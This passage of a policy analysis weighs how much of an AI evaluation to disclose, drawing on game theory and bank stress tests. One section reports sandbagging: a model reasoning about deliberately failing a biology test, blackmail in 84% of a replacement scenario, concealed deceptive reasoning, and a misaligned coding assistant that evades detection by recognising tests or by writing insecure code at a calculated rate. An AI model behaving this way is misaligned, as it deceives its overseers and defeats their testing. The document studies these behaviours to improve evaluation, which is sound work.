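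In both race models, the teams choose their safety levels once, at the same time, and can't promise to slow down. Once firms can make such promises, secrecy becomes a problem. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't monitor each other well, the result is a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out in the hope that the other will quit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a related finding by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rivals observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a lag, so a longer lag means a firm could break an agreement unnoticed for longer.

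Information can also make firms more willing to pledge to give away part of any enormous profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this pledge to the Armstrong model, where it reduces the gain from winning the race, and finds that firms often have more reason to join once everyone's capabilities are known.

A regulator that sees every developer's detailed scores could publish only whether each developer has kept within an agreed limit. Competitors who trust the regulator's checks would then know whether the agreement is holding, but not how far apart they are.

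### How silence can expose a weak defender

Attackers pose a different problem, because they can learn from what an evaluator leaves out. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a well-informed AI system hurts the defender it is trying to help. Suppose an evaluator takes the AI's place and has tested whether a hospital network could withstand attacks that use a new model. The network is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the evaluator can prove which it is but can't fake a result. An attacker reads whatever the evaluator publishes and then chooses what to do. In each cell, the first number is the defender's payoff and the second is the attacker's.

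| Attacker's choice | Payoffs if the defender is strong | Payoffs if the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

With no evaluator, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from staying away, so it makes a minor attack and the defender gets 2.

Now suppose the evaluator, who wants only to help the defender, tests it and then decides whether to publish. If the defender is strong, publishing raises the defender's payoff from 2 to 3, so the evaluator publishes. The attacker knows this, so it infers that any defender without a published result is weak and launches a major attack on it. This is the same unravelling that exposes developers with bad results. Strong defenders get 3 and weak ones get −10, for an average of −3.5, even though each publication helped the defender it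 concerned.

An evaluator that commits in advance to publishing nothing restores the payoff of 2. A law requiring it to publish everything would not restore that payoff, because attackers could read which defenders are weak. Full publication could restore it only if those defenders were prompted to repair their systems before an attack, which the game doesn't allow for.

With full commitment, the evaluator can do better than silence by using the method from Example A. Out of 100 defenders, it labels 40 of the 50 strong ones and 20 of the 50 weak ones "robust", choosing them at random, and labels the rest "unconfirmed". A third of the "robust" group is weak, which is just low enough for the attacker to stay away. Three-quarters of the "unconfirmed" group is weak, which is just low enough for the attacker to prefer a minor attack to a major one. The average payoff rises to 2.6. But the attacker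 only slightly prefers the minor attack, and if it launches a major attack on the 40 "unconfirmed" defenders instead, the average falls to −1.2. An evaluator would have to know the attacker's motives extremely well to risk this instead of staying silent.

Partial disclosure is safer when the evaluator can publish facts that help the defender and withhold facts that help the attacker. Mattsson and colleagues give an example with four equally likely states. In two of them, a defender that knows the state has a move that wins whatever the attacker does. In the other two, the same is true of the attacker. Publishing the state every time leaves the defender with half the prize on average, the same as publishing nothing. Publishing it only in the two states that favour the defender raises this to three-quarters. The evaluator has no reason to break this rule, since revealing either of the other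 states would only help the attacker. In practice, an evaluator might publish a weakness that hospitals can fix by changing a setting and withhold one that nobody yet knows how to fix.

Private reporting can also do harm. In another of their games, an informed adviser tells only the defender what it knows. The attacker can't read the message but knows that the defender has received it, and so changes its plan. The defender gets a payoff of 2, instead of the 3 it would have had if everyone knew the defender was uninformed. Confidential reports to a regulator could have the same effect if attackers anticipate how the regulator will act on them, but whether they do in any real case depends on the payoffs.

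### Giving defenders a head start

An evaluator can also choose the order in which readers learn a result. The closest recent work concerns access to models, but its reasoning also applies to some test results. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a developer whose new system can find software flaws. A defender has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. Releasing the system to both at once speeds both up, but the attacker still has an advantage because it has fewer steps to complete. If the developer releases it to neither, nobody gains a head start.

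Releasing the model to defenders first does better than both. In the case based on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with two flaws to fix, the developer's best choice is to give defenders 24 weeks alone with the model, which cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. With one flaw, the best window is 12 weeks. Neither window is ready for a developer to adopt, because the researchers chose the penalty for delay themselves, from a range in which the decision isn't trivial, and took the models' abilities from estimates by five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1. The ranking of the options is more robust, because when they varied the estimates, early access for defenders came out best in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the model.

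This suggests telling the people who can repair a flaw about a report on cyberattacks first, then telling the public on a date fixed in advance. Landolt and colleagues draw on older work on software flaws, in which the best deadline is long enough for a company to write a patch but short enough to make it hurry. Withholding a result indefinitely removes that pressure.

In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) adds that a head start is useful only if defenders have a reason to use it. In his model, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for flaws. Making the bank pay for more of the damage leads it to repair more, but an attacker that expects the repairs hurries to strike before them. The bank's extra spending can then exceed the harm it prevents. A longer head start for the bank reduces this problem and allows stricter liability, but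 a long delay is harmful if many other people would benefit from the model. The best policy can be to withhold the model, stage its release or release it immediately, depending on these trade-offs.

The case for giving defenders a head start before publication is weaker in biology. DNA synthesis companies can update their screening after a confidential warning, but no equivalent of a software patch can protect the public from a new pathogen within nine weeks. With a fixed publication date, the results would often become public before a defence was ready.

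### Comparing publication with a confidential report

Suppose the regulator will see the full results either way. Publishing them does the public harm c, through misuse or a faster race. Keeping them confidential does harm a, because outsiders can't scrutinise them, and the confidential report leaks with probability l, in which case the public suffers c as well. The expected harm from confidentiality is therefore a + lc, which is less than the harm from publication when (1 − l)c is greater than a.

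If c is 10 and a is 6, confidentiality is better when the chance of a leak is 30%, since 10 × 0.7 is 7, which is more than 6. It is worse when the chance is 50%, since 10 × 0.5 is only 5.

The formula assumes that a leak does the same harm as publication and brings none of the benefits. But a leak to a newspaper would also bring scrutiny, so the expected loss from confidentiality would be lc + (1 − l)a, and confidentiality would beat publication whenever c is greater than a, however likely the leak. Theft by an attacker could be worse than the formula assumes, because the attacker would learn of a weakness without the defenders knowing of it. If theft does 20 units of harm instead of 10, a 30% chance of it raises the expected loss from confidentiality to 12, and publication is better.

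None of the works above quantifies c for an evaluation result. Even its sign is uncertain, because in the race models publication can reduce the danger when luck matters or when firms are trying to keep an agreement. The misuse part of c is easier to judge for particular kinds of content. A working exploit has a high c and contains little that the public needs to know. A statement that a model has crossed a threshold has a much lower c, unless nobody had thought the capability possible.

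There is little direct evidence on leaks. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported two notable security incidents from that year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public infrastructure systematically. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Two incidents at one organisation are too few to estimate the probability of a leak, but they show that people are trying to break into evaluators' systems.

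The chance of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If each organisation that receives a report independently has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five recipients and about 33% with twenty. Adding a few outside experts might recover much of the lost scrutiny at a modest risk, but sharing the report widely starts to carry the same risks as publishing it.

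Outsiders find things that developers leave unclear. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analyst who read OpenAI's published biology tests for o1-preview and couldn't tell whether the model met the company's own definition of high risk. The analyst doubted that OpenAI could tell either. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that sharing a developer's internal results with outside evaluators helps them interpret their own findings and check the developer's safety claims, but adds to the developer's security risks.

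The value of outside scrutiny also depends on the regulator. A competent regulator with the public's priorities might miss little that outsiders would catch. A lenient one, like the regulator in Example C, would release moderately dangerous models even after reading the full report, and if the report were confidential, nobody outside could object. Secrecy therefore does the most harm where the regulator is weakest, and a regulator that wants to avoid criticism has a reason to overstate c.

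### Dividing a report among several groups of readers

An evaluator can make the comparison separately for each item in a report, publishing the threshold verdict but sharing an exploit or an elicitation technique only with readers who need it to check the verdict. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured a system of this kind, with the broad findings of risk models shared widely and detailed scenarios and parameters reserved for trusted technical bodies. Some wanted access to depend on a reader's security clearance or legal mandate. Participants also asked what would protect a developer, an evaluator or a government body that disclosed a risk before anyone had a remedy for it. Without such protection, the fear of being sued may keep information even from the trusted readers.

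The independent experts in the proposal by Kolt and colleagues would also advise both developers and governments. Governments also need rules for sharing information with each other. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a proposal about the British and American institutes that test AI models, considers giving other countries' institutes the results of pre-release tests after the model is released. This would build trust and agreement about what the leading models can do. Even after that delay, sharing the details unilaterally could damage relations with the developers.

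Current promises are looser than these proposals. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's policy, under which the developer aims to inform governments when a model reaches a critical capability and poses a serious, unaddressed risk to public safety. The policy lets the developer decide what to tell them and doesn't commit it to publishing evaluation reports. A regulator that relied on such a promise might learn too little, which would undermine the argument for telling the public less, because that argument mainly depends on the regulator being well informed.

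METR's June 2025 note, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, set out its views on what would give outsiders visibility into AI risk. The practical details remained unsettled a year later. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and what the public should be told. METR also says it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. That limits what competitors can learn about who is ahead, but it also makes it harder for customers and legislators to see which company is the least careful.

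*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers how little an outside reviewer could publish. One option is to publish only the developer's name and the purpose and dates of the review. This has a low c and at least shows that a result exists, so readers who know what the review covered can be suspicious if the developer never mentions the outcome. But the public can't judge whether the developer fixed what the reviewers found. Publishing the developer's planned follow-up actions would make it more accountable for the fixes, and a plan to strengthen a safeguard by a given date can often omit the details an attacker would need.

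## How disclosure rules change what gets tested and how hard

So far, the evaluator has had a test result, and the disclosure rule has only determined who learns it. But a developer that expects to be forced to reveal bad news may decide not to look for it. Blackwell's guarantee assumes a fixed set of tests, so giving a regulator the right to see every result could still leave it with fewer results to read.

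### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

In Example E, approval of a new model is worth 10 to its developer. A perfect test for dangerous capabilities costs 0.5, and early warning of flaws is worth 1 because flaws are cheaper to fix before release. The prior probability of danger is 0.15 and, as in Example D, the regulator approves a model if the posterior is 0.2 or less. Developers that find no danger don't bother to publish, so silence leaves the probability at 0.15 and the regulator approves.

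If the developer may withhold its results, testing brings a net gain of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it tests. If testing is optional but any result must be disclosed, testing also carries a 15% chance of losing an approval worth 10, an expected loss of 1.5. The net gain is then 1 − 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so the developer doesn't test.

| Rule | Developer's net gain from testing | Does it test? | Dangerous models approved, per 100 | The same, if developers repair a third of the dangerous models they find |
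|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results at the developer's discretion | +0.5 | yes | 15 | 10 |
| Duty to disclose, testing optional | −1 | no | 15 | 15 |
| Duty to test and disclose | −1 | yes | 0 | 0 |

Discretion helps the public here only if developers act on what they find. A disclosure rule discourages testing less if it gives developers time to repair a model before the regulator decides. If a repaired model can still win approval, a developer that can repair a third of its dangerous models loses only 0.5 by testing, and one that can repair two-thirds breaks even.

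Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse the same trade-off for ordinary products. Firms in their model can pay to learn how much harm a product would cause, and consumers draw conclusions from a firm's silence. Firms always gather more information when disclosure is voluntary, but society may be better off under either rule. Mandatory disclosure lets consumers see the bad results, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to discover and publish more good ones, so consumers buy safe products they would otherwise have avoided. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which effect is larger.

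Firms test more under voluntary disclosure partly because they can hide bad news, and partly because consumers become suspicious of silence, which hurts firms that haven't tested. The same can happen in Example E if every developer tests and those with clean results publish them. The regulator then treats silence as proof of danger, so a developer that skips the test gets nothing, while one that takes it can expect 9. All developers therefore test, and the regulator restricts all 15 dangerous models without any legal duty to disclose. Such a duty would remove this pressure, because silence from a developer that obeyed the law would mean it hadn't tested. The regulator would go back to a 0.15 probability of danger and approve the model.

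In Example E, a disclosure duty would deter the developer from testing even if the test were free, because testing would leave it 0.5 worse off. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) studies free tests, which only the fear of bad news can deter a firm from running. When tests cost money, a firm may also test too little because others get much of the benefit. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that, with linear demand and mandatory disclosure, the firm captures exactly half of the information's value to society.

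Liability can make the disclosure rule irrelevant. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect if firms have to pay for all the harm their products cause, because consumers know they will receive compensation. Suppose the developer in Example E had to pay 20 for every dangerous model it released. It would withdraw any model it knew to be dangerous, whatever the disclosure rule, and testing would raise its expected payoff from 7 to 9. Liability is least reliable for the largest disasters, because the developer may be unable to pay for all the harm. If bankruptcy limited the bill to 8, the developer would rather release a model it knew to be dangerous and keep quiet.

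### Requiring the test as well as the result

A duty to test prevents a developer from choosing to stay ignorant. The developer in Example E then expects a payoff of 9 instead of the 10 it would get by not testing, so it still has good reason to build models. If inspectors catch every developer that skips the test, a penalty of a little over 1 is enough to deter skipping. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a government with perfect control over information gathering should require firms to disclose what they learn.

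No government has that control, and a developer can satisfy a duty to test with an easy test. Suppose a weaker test finds half of the dangerous models, costs half as much and gives half the early warning. It leaves the developer worse off by 0.5 instead of 1, so a developer that has to disclose the results will choose the weakest test the law accepts. If the same developer could decide whether to disclose them, it would choose the full test. A duty to test therefore has to specify how rigorous the test must be. Such rules leave gaps even for simple products. Polinsky and Shavell mention that US rules required bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test for fire resistance but not toxic smoke.

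Letting the party that wants to pass choose the test has a similar effect in markets. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what to test and disclose. A planner could give buyers better information and reduce wasteful spending on tests by raising the passing standard.

Approval regulation gives the regulator more influence over the test. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define it as mandatory testing plus the power to block later steps, such as release, based on the results. The power to block release makes a test worth more to the developer. In Example E, a developer that can hide its results would pay at most 1 for a test, but it would pay up to 9.5 if it couldn't get approval without one, so the regulator could demand much more expensive testing. Carpenter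 and Ezell cite models by Carpenter and Ting and by Henry and Ottaviani in which firms test more because the regulator sets a higher bar for release than they would.

The rule has to bind the regulator as well. At a prior of 0.15, the regulator in Example E would rather approve an untested model than refuse it, and a developer that expected this would skip the test. At a prior of 0.25, the regulator would refuse untested models anyway, so the developer would get 8 from testing and nothing otherwise. Approval regulation therefore most needs legal backing for models that regulators consider fairly safe.

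Such a system also requires the regulator to be able to tell that a test has taken place, which is easier with drug trials than with informal AI tests. Carpenter and Ezell have further doubts about applying it to frontier AI, because the regulated product is hard to define and there is no settled list of harms to look for. The small number of leading developers may make supervision easier. Each also expects to seek approval for later models, which gives it a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

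*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) supports combining required testing with approval for a different reason. In their model, a developer can release an AI system to a limited group of users and learn from the results, but it is more optimistic than the public about the harm to others. Making the developer pay for the actual damage doesn't fully correct its behaviour, because it expects the bill to be small. A tax could correct for this optimism if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was, but developers would exaggerate their worries to lower the tax. The regulator gets the best possible outcome by setting the size of the trial, then approving or withdrawing the system based on what the trial shows.

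That result covers only part of the problem in Example E. The "test" in Guerreiro and colleagues' model exposes real users to the system, so the regulator mainly has to stop the developer from making the trial too large. Everyone sees any information the trial produces. A laboratory test for dangerous capabilities harms nobody if its results stay secure, and the developer may see the result before anyone else. The case for approval carries over to laboratory tests only if the regulator can also make sure the developer tests hard enough and reports what it finds.

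### Keeping the test secret from the developer

Once approval depends on a test, the developer gains by passing it whether or not the model is safe. The evaluator can reduce this problem by withholding the questions or scoring method from the developer. This doesn't conflict with full disclosure to the regulator, which can still see the test, the answers and the result.

Leitner and Williams (2020) ask in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* whether a bank regulator should reveal the models it uses to judge banks' investments. A bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky asset would perform in a crisis, while the regulator has only a noisy estimate. If the regulator reveals its estimate in advance, the bank buys any risky asset that will pass, including bad ones. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank may avoid even good assets for fear of failing.

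Suppose an AI developer faces a similar choice about adding biology training to a model. It gains 1 if the model passes the test and loses 3 if it fails, so it adds the training only if the chance of passing is at least 75%. A version that would benefit the public passes 70% of the time, and a harmful version passes 30% of the time. If the test is secret, the developer builds neither version. If an easier pass mark raises those chances to 80% and 45%, it builds only the beneficial version. If it could see the result in advance, it would build the harmful version whenever that version would pass.

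Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy always beats full transparency if the regulator can adjust the pass mark freely, but partial disclosure can be better than either. If passing were worth 27 to the developer instead of 1, it would add the training whenever the chance of passing was at least 10%. A secret test hard enough to deter the harmful version would often fail the beneficial one too. The regulator can instead announce whether its estimate is above or below a cutoff. Announcing a low estimate discourages the training without such a high failure rate, although announcing a high one encourages some harmful training.

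In Leitner and Williams's model, a hard test with partial disclosure suits banks with a strong appetite for risk, and an easy secret test suits cautious ones. Frontier developers probably resemble the first group, because they stand to gain a great deal from each release. Full transparency can beat secrecy if the regulator has to apply the same pass mark to very different banks. Leitner and Williams also warn that showing how the regulator's model treats sample portfolios could lead banks to hold similar assets. Sample questions might likewise lead AI developers to prepare for the same dangers and overlook the rest.

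An uncertain pass mark can also encourage a developer to share its own evidence. Lichtig and Mass (2024), in *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games*, add a regulator's own rough test to Dye's setting, in which a silent developer may have nothing to report. Suppose a developer can prove that its model scores 0.6 on a safety scale from 0 to 1. If it stays silent, the regulator treats a pass on its own test as a score of 0.7 and a fail as 0.3. A developer that is sure to pass will stay silent. If uncertainty about the pass mark lowers its chance of passing to 70%, silence gives it an average score of only 0.58, so it discloses. However, this uncertainty also makes the regulator's test less informative about developers that have no evidence.

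A developer that knows the test may also neglect everything the test leaves out. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model an evaluator that knows only some of the tasks that matter and a developer that may know of others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If the evaluator draws a task at random from a private list, the developer works on every task it thinks might be on the list, possibly including some the evaluator has never considered. For dangerous capabilities, a private list could lead the developer to build safeguards against a whole class of misuse instead of blocking the questions on a known test.

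Such a test gives noisier scores. Using more tasks per round reduces the noise but shows the developer more of the private list each time. Truong and colleagues derive an upper limit on the resulting loss that grows with kt/(kt + F), where k is the number of tasks per round, t the number of rounds and F the number of possible tasks. With 400 possible tasks, this fraction is 11% after 50 rounds of one task and 50% after 50 rounds of eight tasks. The evaluator can counter the leak by continually adding tasks that cover gaps in its list, for example after users report failures.

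Truong and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. They used the answers of 48 AI systems to 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills, then built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew about only four of the skills and 90 of the tasks. When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer ignored the other four skills, no matter how many tasks the evaluator used. With random private tests, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best result for society.

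Truong and colleagues then repeated the game for 200 rounds. Without new kinds of tasks, the developer's effort narrowed steadily, and faster when each round revealed more tasks. When the evaluator kept correcting its list, the loss rose at first and then fell. The total loss ranged from below 0.1 to almost 8, depending on how many tasks each round revealed and how fast the evaluator made corrections. It was highest when the evaluator revealed many tasks and corrected its list slowly, which the researchers say many benchmarks do by default.

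The simulated developer follows a formula, so the experiment can't show how a real company would respond. The recommended number of tasks also depends on how much noise matters to the evaluator. The formula for that number gives noise and narrow effort equal weight. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and each correction replaces 10% of the evaluator's mix of tasks, it recommends only about two tasks per round. An evaluator deciding whether a model could help build a weapon would want many more tasks to reduce noise, and would then need to replace them faster. That may be difficult, since Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known collection of AI benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years.

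### When the model itself responds to the test

A model may also adjust its behaviour to how people will use its score, even if it has no desires. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode. The system only has to behave as if it were reasoning strategically, whether because someone programmed it that way or because training produced the behaviour.

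Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, proves that a system seeking deployment underperforms more when its scores have more influence. In the October version of the paper, an AI system can score anywhere from zero up to its true capability. Any shortfall from that capability reduces the system's payoff by half the square of the shortfall. The evaluator reveals the score with a set probability, and a higher revealed score makes deployment less likely. The shortfall that maximizes the system's payoff is the probability of revelation, times the value the system places on future deployment, times the amount each point of revealed score lowers its chance of deployment.

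Suppose a system has a capability of 0.8 and values future deployment at 1, and each extra 0.1 on a revealed score lowers its chance of deployment by five percentage points. If the evaluator always reveals the score, the system scores 0.3. If the evaluator reveals it 40% of the time, the system scores 0.6. If the evaluator never reveals it, the system scores its full 0.8, so the score is most accurate when nobody uses it. The same arithmetic applies to a developer that puts too little effort into drawing out what its model can do.

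A regulator that knew the system's motives could add the 0.5 back. But this correction fails for weaker systems, because systems with capabilities of 0.3 and 0.5 would both score zero. If the evaluator revealed scores only 40% of the time, those systems would score 0.1 and 0.3, so the regulator could tell them apart when it saw their scores. Withholding some results can make the revealed ones more informative. However, the regulator would have to decide without a score the other 60% of the time, and the evaluator would have to keep its promise even when a result was alarming. A real regulator also wouldn't know how large a correction to make, or whether the system was underperforming at all.

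Tian's result is a theorem about a system with an assumed goal, so it can't show how often real models behave this way. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a case in which Claude 3.7 read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. In its written reasoning, it planned to give some wrong answers to stay below 50%. It then reconsidered because it thought this was probably a test of ethical behaviour, and submitted the correct answers. The example shows that a model can connect its score to its deployment and work out how to underperform, but a single transcript can't show how often models do this.

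Kovařík and colleagues also cite a test scenario, reported in 2025, in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 84% of the time when it believed another model was about to replace it. This suggests models can act against a threat to their continued use, at least in an invented setting, but it doesn't measure deliberate failure on a capability test. They also report that when OpenAI penalised a model for showing deceptive reasoning, the model learned to hide the signs and continued the bad behaviour. Reading a model's reasoning may therefore not be enough to detect underperformance.

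To show why evaluators need game theory, Kovařík and colleagues describe a company that tests an AI coding assistant 1,000 times before using it 10,000 times. The assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it would deliberately write insecure code. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code at random in 1% of tasks, passing every test would cut the probability of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that recognised every test would behave well in all of them, and the probability would stay at 50%. Even if it failed to recognise 1% of the tests and wrote insecure code in 1% of those, a perfect record would lower the probability only to about 47%.

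The tests become useful again if the assistant can't tell them from real work. If it wants to produce as much insecure code as possible, its best strategy is then to write it in about one task in a thousand, which gives it a 37% chance of passing all the tests and an average of fewer than four insecure programs. So an evaluator can gain more by making tests realistic than by adding tests that the assistant will recognise. Similarly, antivirus companies build decoy computers, and virus writers try to detect them.

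An evaluator can also look for underperformance by comparing tests that reward different behaviour. In another of Tian's examples, two AI systems compete for a single deployment, and a higher score improves a system's chances, so both make an effort to score well even though effort reduces their utility. Commercial benchmarks give developers a similar reason to show what their models can do, while tests for dangerous capabilities give them a reason to hide it. If a model does very well on ordinary laboratory biology and poorly on closely related dangerous tasks, the regulator has reason to ask for more testing. This comparison would be hard to make if the developer published only a verdict for each area.

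## What bank stress tests show about partial disclosure

Since the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors have had to decide how much of each stress test to publish. In a stress test, a supervisor estimates how much each bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession and how much capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) it would have left. The 2026 US test covered 32 banks (Mondo Visione, *Federal Reserve Board Finalizes Hypothetical Scenarios For Its Annual Stress Test*, 2026). The Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, estimated that these banks would lose more than $708 billion in its hypothetical recession, but that their capital would fall by only 1.6 percentage points overall and stay above the required minimum.

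In 2008, investors couldn't tell which banks held the worst loans, and banks became reluctant to deal with each other. The Federal Reserve responded in 2009 by testing the 19 largest US banks, publishing a result for each and telling ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in new capital. But during the same crisis, it kept secret the names of banks that borrowed from its special lending facilities. *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) lists market discipline and supervisory discipline as two benefits of publication. The first means roughly that investors can charge a risky bank more for its funding, and the second that outsiders can check whether the supervisor is doing its job.

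### Why a weak bank may need investors to know less

*Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) makes the main argument against publishing everything. Banks protect themselves by sharing risk, such as by selling an asset of uncertain value for a fixed price. Once everyone knows that a bank's asset is bad, nobody will pay enough for it to protect the bank. In Smith School of Business' *Stress Tests*, the economist Pierre Chaigneau compares this to insurance, since no company would insure your house if everyone knew it would burn down next year. Economists call this loss of risk sharing the *Hirshleifer effect*. But if investors think the average bank is in trouble, they will offer too little to protect any bank, and the supervisor has to reveal something to get them to pay more.

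In Example F, each of 100 banks owns one asset and fails if it ends up with less than 100 units of cash. The supervisor's test sorts the banks into strong, middling and weak, with assets worth 120, 85 and 60 on average. Every asset then turns out to be worth 45 units more or less than expected, with equal probability, so a bank that keeps its asset has a 50% chance of failing. A bank that sells its asset for at least 100 is safe. Investors pay a bank the average asset value among banks with the same report. The banks don't know which group they are in, perhaps because it depends on the health of other banks that only the supervisor can examine.

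In good times, 60 banks are strong, 30 are middling and 10 are weak, for an average value of 103.5. In bad times the numbers are 30, 40 and 30, and the average is 88.

| What the supervisor publishes | Failures in good times | Failures in bad times |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 |
| Every result | 20 | 35 |
| "Sound" for strong and middling banks, "weak" for the rest | 5 | 15 |

In good times the supervisor should publish nothing, because investors will then pay 103.5 for any bank's asset, which is enough to keep every bank safe. In bad times, if the supervisor publishes nothing, they will pay only 88, so no bank can save itself by selling. The cutoff rule in the last row works because the assets of the 70 "sound" banks are worth exactly 100 on average. As in Example A, the sender pools good and bad cases until the receiver is only just willing to act. Investors break even, while strong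 banks each lose 20 by selling an asset worth 120 for 100.

Goldstein and Leitner prove that this pattern holds generally when banks don't know their own type. Publishing nothing achieves the best outcome if the average bank is worth at least the critical amount, but only partial disclosure achieves it if the average is lower. Full disclosure does equally well only if every bank is above the critical amount, when no bank needs help from the others.

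Partial disclosure sometimes works better without a cutoff. Suppose each asset has an 80% chance of ending 15 units above its expected value and a 20% chance of ending 60 units below it. Strong and middling banks that keep their assets then fail 20% of the time, and weak ones always fail. In bad times, the cutoff rule would leave 30 failures. The supervisor could cut this to 23 by grouping the strong banks with 15 of the weak ones and leaving out the middling banks. Rescuing a weak bank uses up 40 units of the strong banks' surplus, compared with 15 for a middling one, but it prevents five times as many failures on average.

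Goldstein and Leitner therefore rank banks by the failures prevented per unit of surplus. With normally or uniformly distributed risks, this ratio is highest for banks just below the critical amount, so a cutoff is best. The best rule skips the banks in the middle only when the ratio is higher for weaker banks, which can happen if there is a small chance of very large losses.

### When banks know their own condition

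The supervisor is less able to pool results if the banks already know them. Suppose each bank in Example F knows its own type and loses 10 units if it fails. With the original risk of 45 units either way, a strong bank can expect 115 from keeping its asset, so it would no longer sell for the 103.5 that investors offer in good times. Publishing nothing would then lead to 50 failures, even though the average bank is sound.

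The supervisor can still group the 60 strong banks with 10 of the middling ones, which gives an average of exactly 115 and leaves 15 failures. But it can't do this if it has to give identical banks the same report, because adding all the middling banks or all the weak ones would bring the average below 115. It then can't do better than full disclosure, which leaves 20 failures. In some versions of their model, Goldstein and Leitner find that full disclosure is the only rule that achieves the best outcome, because no strong bank will accept a price based on the average of a group that includes weaker banks.

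Under random rules, the weakest banks that the supervisor rescues can sell for more than healthier banks do. Suppose some strong banks will accept a price of 105 and others insist on 115. Moving a bank worth 90 from the 105 group to the 115 group raises the cost of including it, which is the gap between the price and its value, from 15 to 25, an increase of two-thirds. For a bank worth 60, the cost rises from 45 to 55, or by less than a quarter. The supervisor therefore does best to group the weakest banks it rescues with the strongest banks, which insist on 115.

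If a disclosure rule treated weaker banks better than stronger ones, a bank could profit by destroying some of its own value. When Goldstein and Leitner allow banks to do this and forbid the supervisor to randomize, the best rule never treats a weaker bank better than a stronger one. An AI evaluator should follow the same restriction, because a developer would have little reason to make a model safer if the safer model could get a worse label.

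### Government money and the supervisor's word

The more money a government can give banks, the less it may need to hide which ones are weak. Goldstein and Leitner give an example of two banks that each need 100 units, one worth 120 and the other 40, and a government with 40 to spend. If the government gives all 40 to the weak bank, investors can tell which bank it is and will pay only 80 for it. If it gives each bank 20 without revealing which is weak, the banks are worth 140 and 60. Investors pay the average of 100 for each, and both are safe. With 60 to spend, the government could openly bring the weak bank up to 100 and would not need secrecy.

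The US government did something similar in 2008, when it put capital into nine large institutions of differing strength. The chair of the Federal Reserve later said that officials had chosen a broad group to avoid marking any one bank as weak. Goldstein and Leitner also cite *Runs versus Lemons* (2017), in which Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon study how a government's fiscal capacity affects what it discloses. Chaigneau advises regulators to have private capital or government support ready before they identify the weak banks. In AI, a tested patch or a working safeguard serves the same purpose, so an evaluator that has one ready can publish an alarming result sooner and in more detail.

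Without such a fund, the outcome depends on whether investors trust the labels. After seeing the results, the supervisor in Example F would like to call a few weak banks "sound" too. If investors suspect this, they will offer less than 100 for the whole group, and the strong and middling banks will also lose their protection. Goldstein and Leitner note that false labels are less tempting if the banks insure each other directly, because a group with too many weak members would run out of money and could fail together.

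The supervisor must also be willing to switch policies when conditions change. Chaigneau's own research with Matthieu Bouvard and Adolfo de Motta is about solvent banks that depend on short-term loans and could fail if lenders refused to renew them. They too find that supervisors should reveal little about individual banks in good times and more in bad times. But because investors know this, they treat the release of bank-by-bank results as a sign of trouble, which gives the supervisor a reason to delay. Chaigneau suggests protecting supervisors from political pressure, as governments did with central banks to make their promises of low inflation believable.

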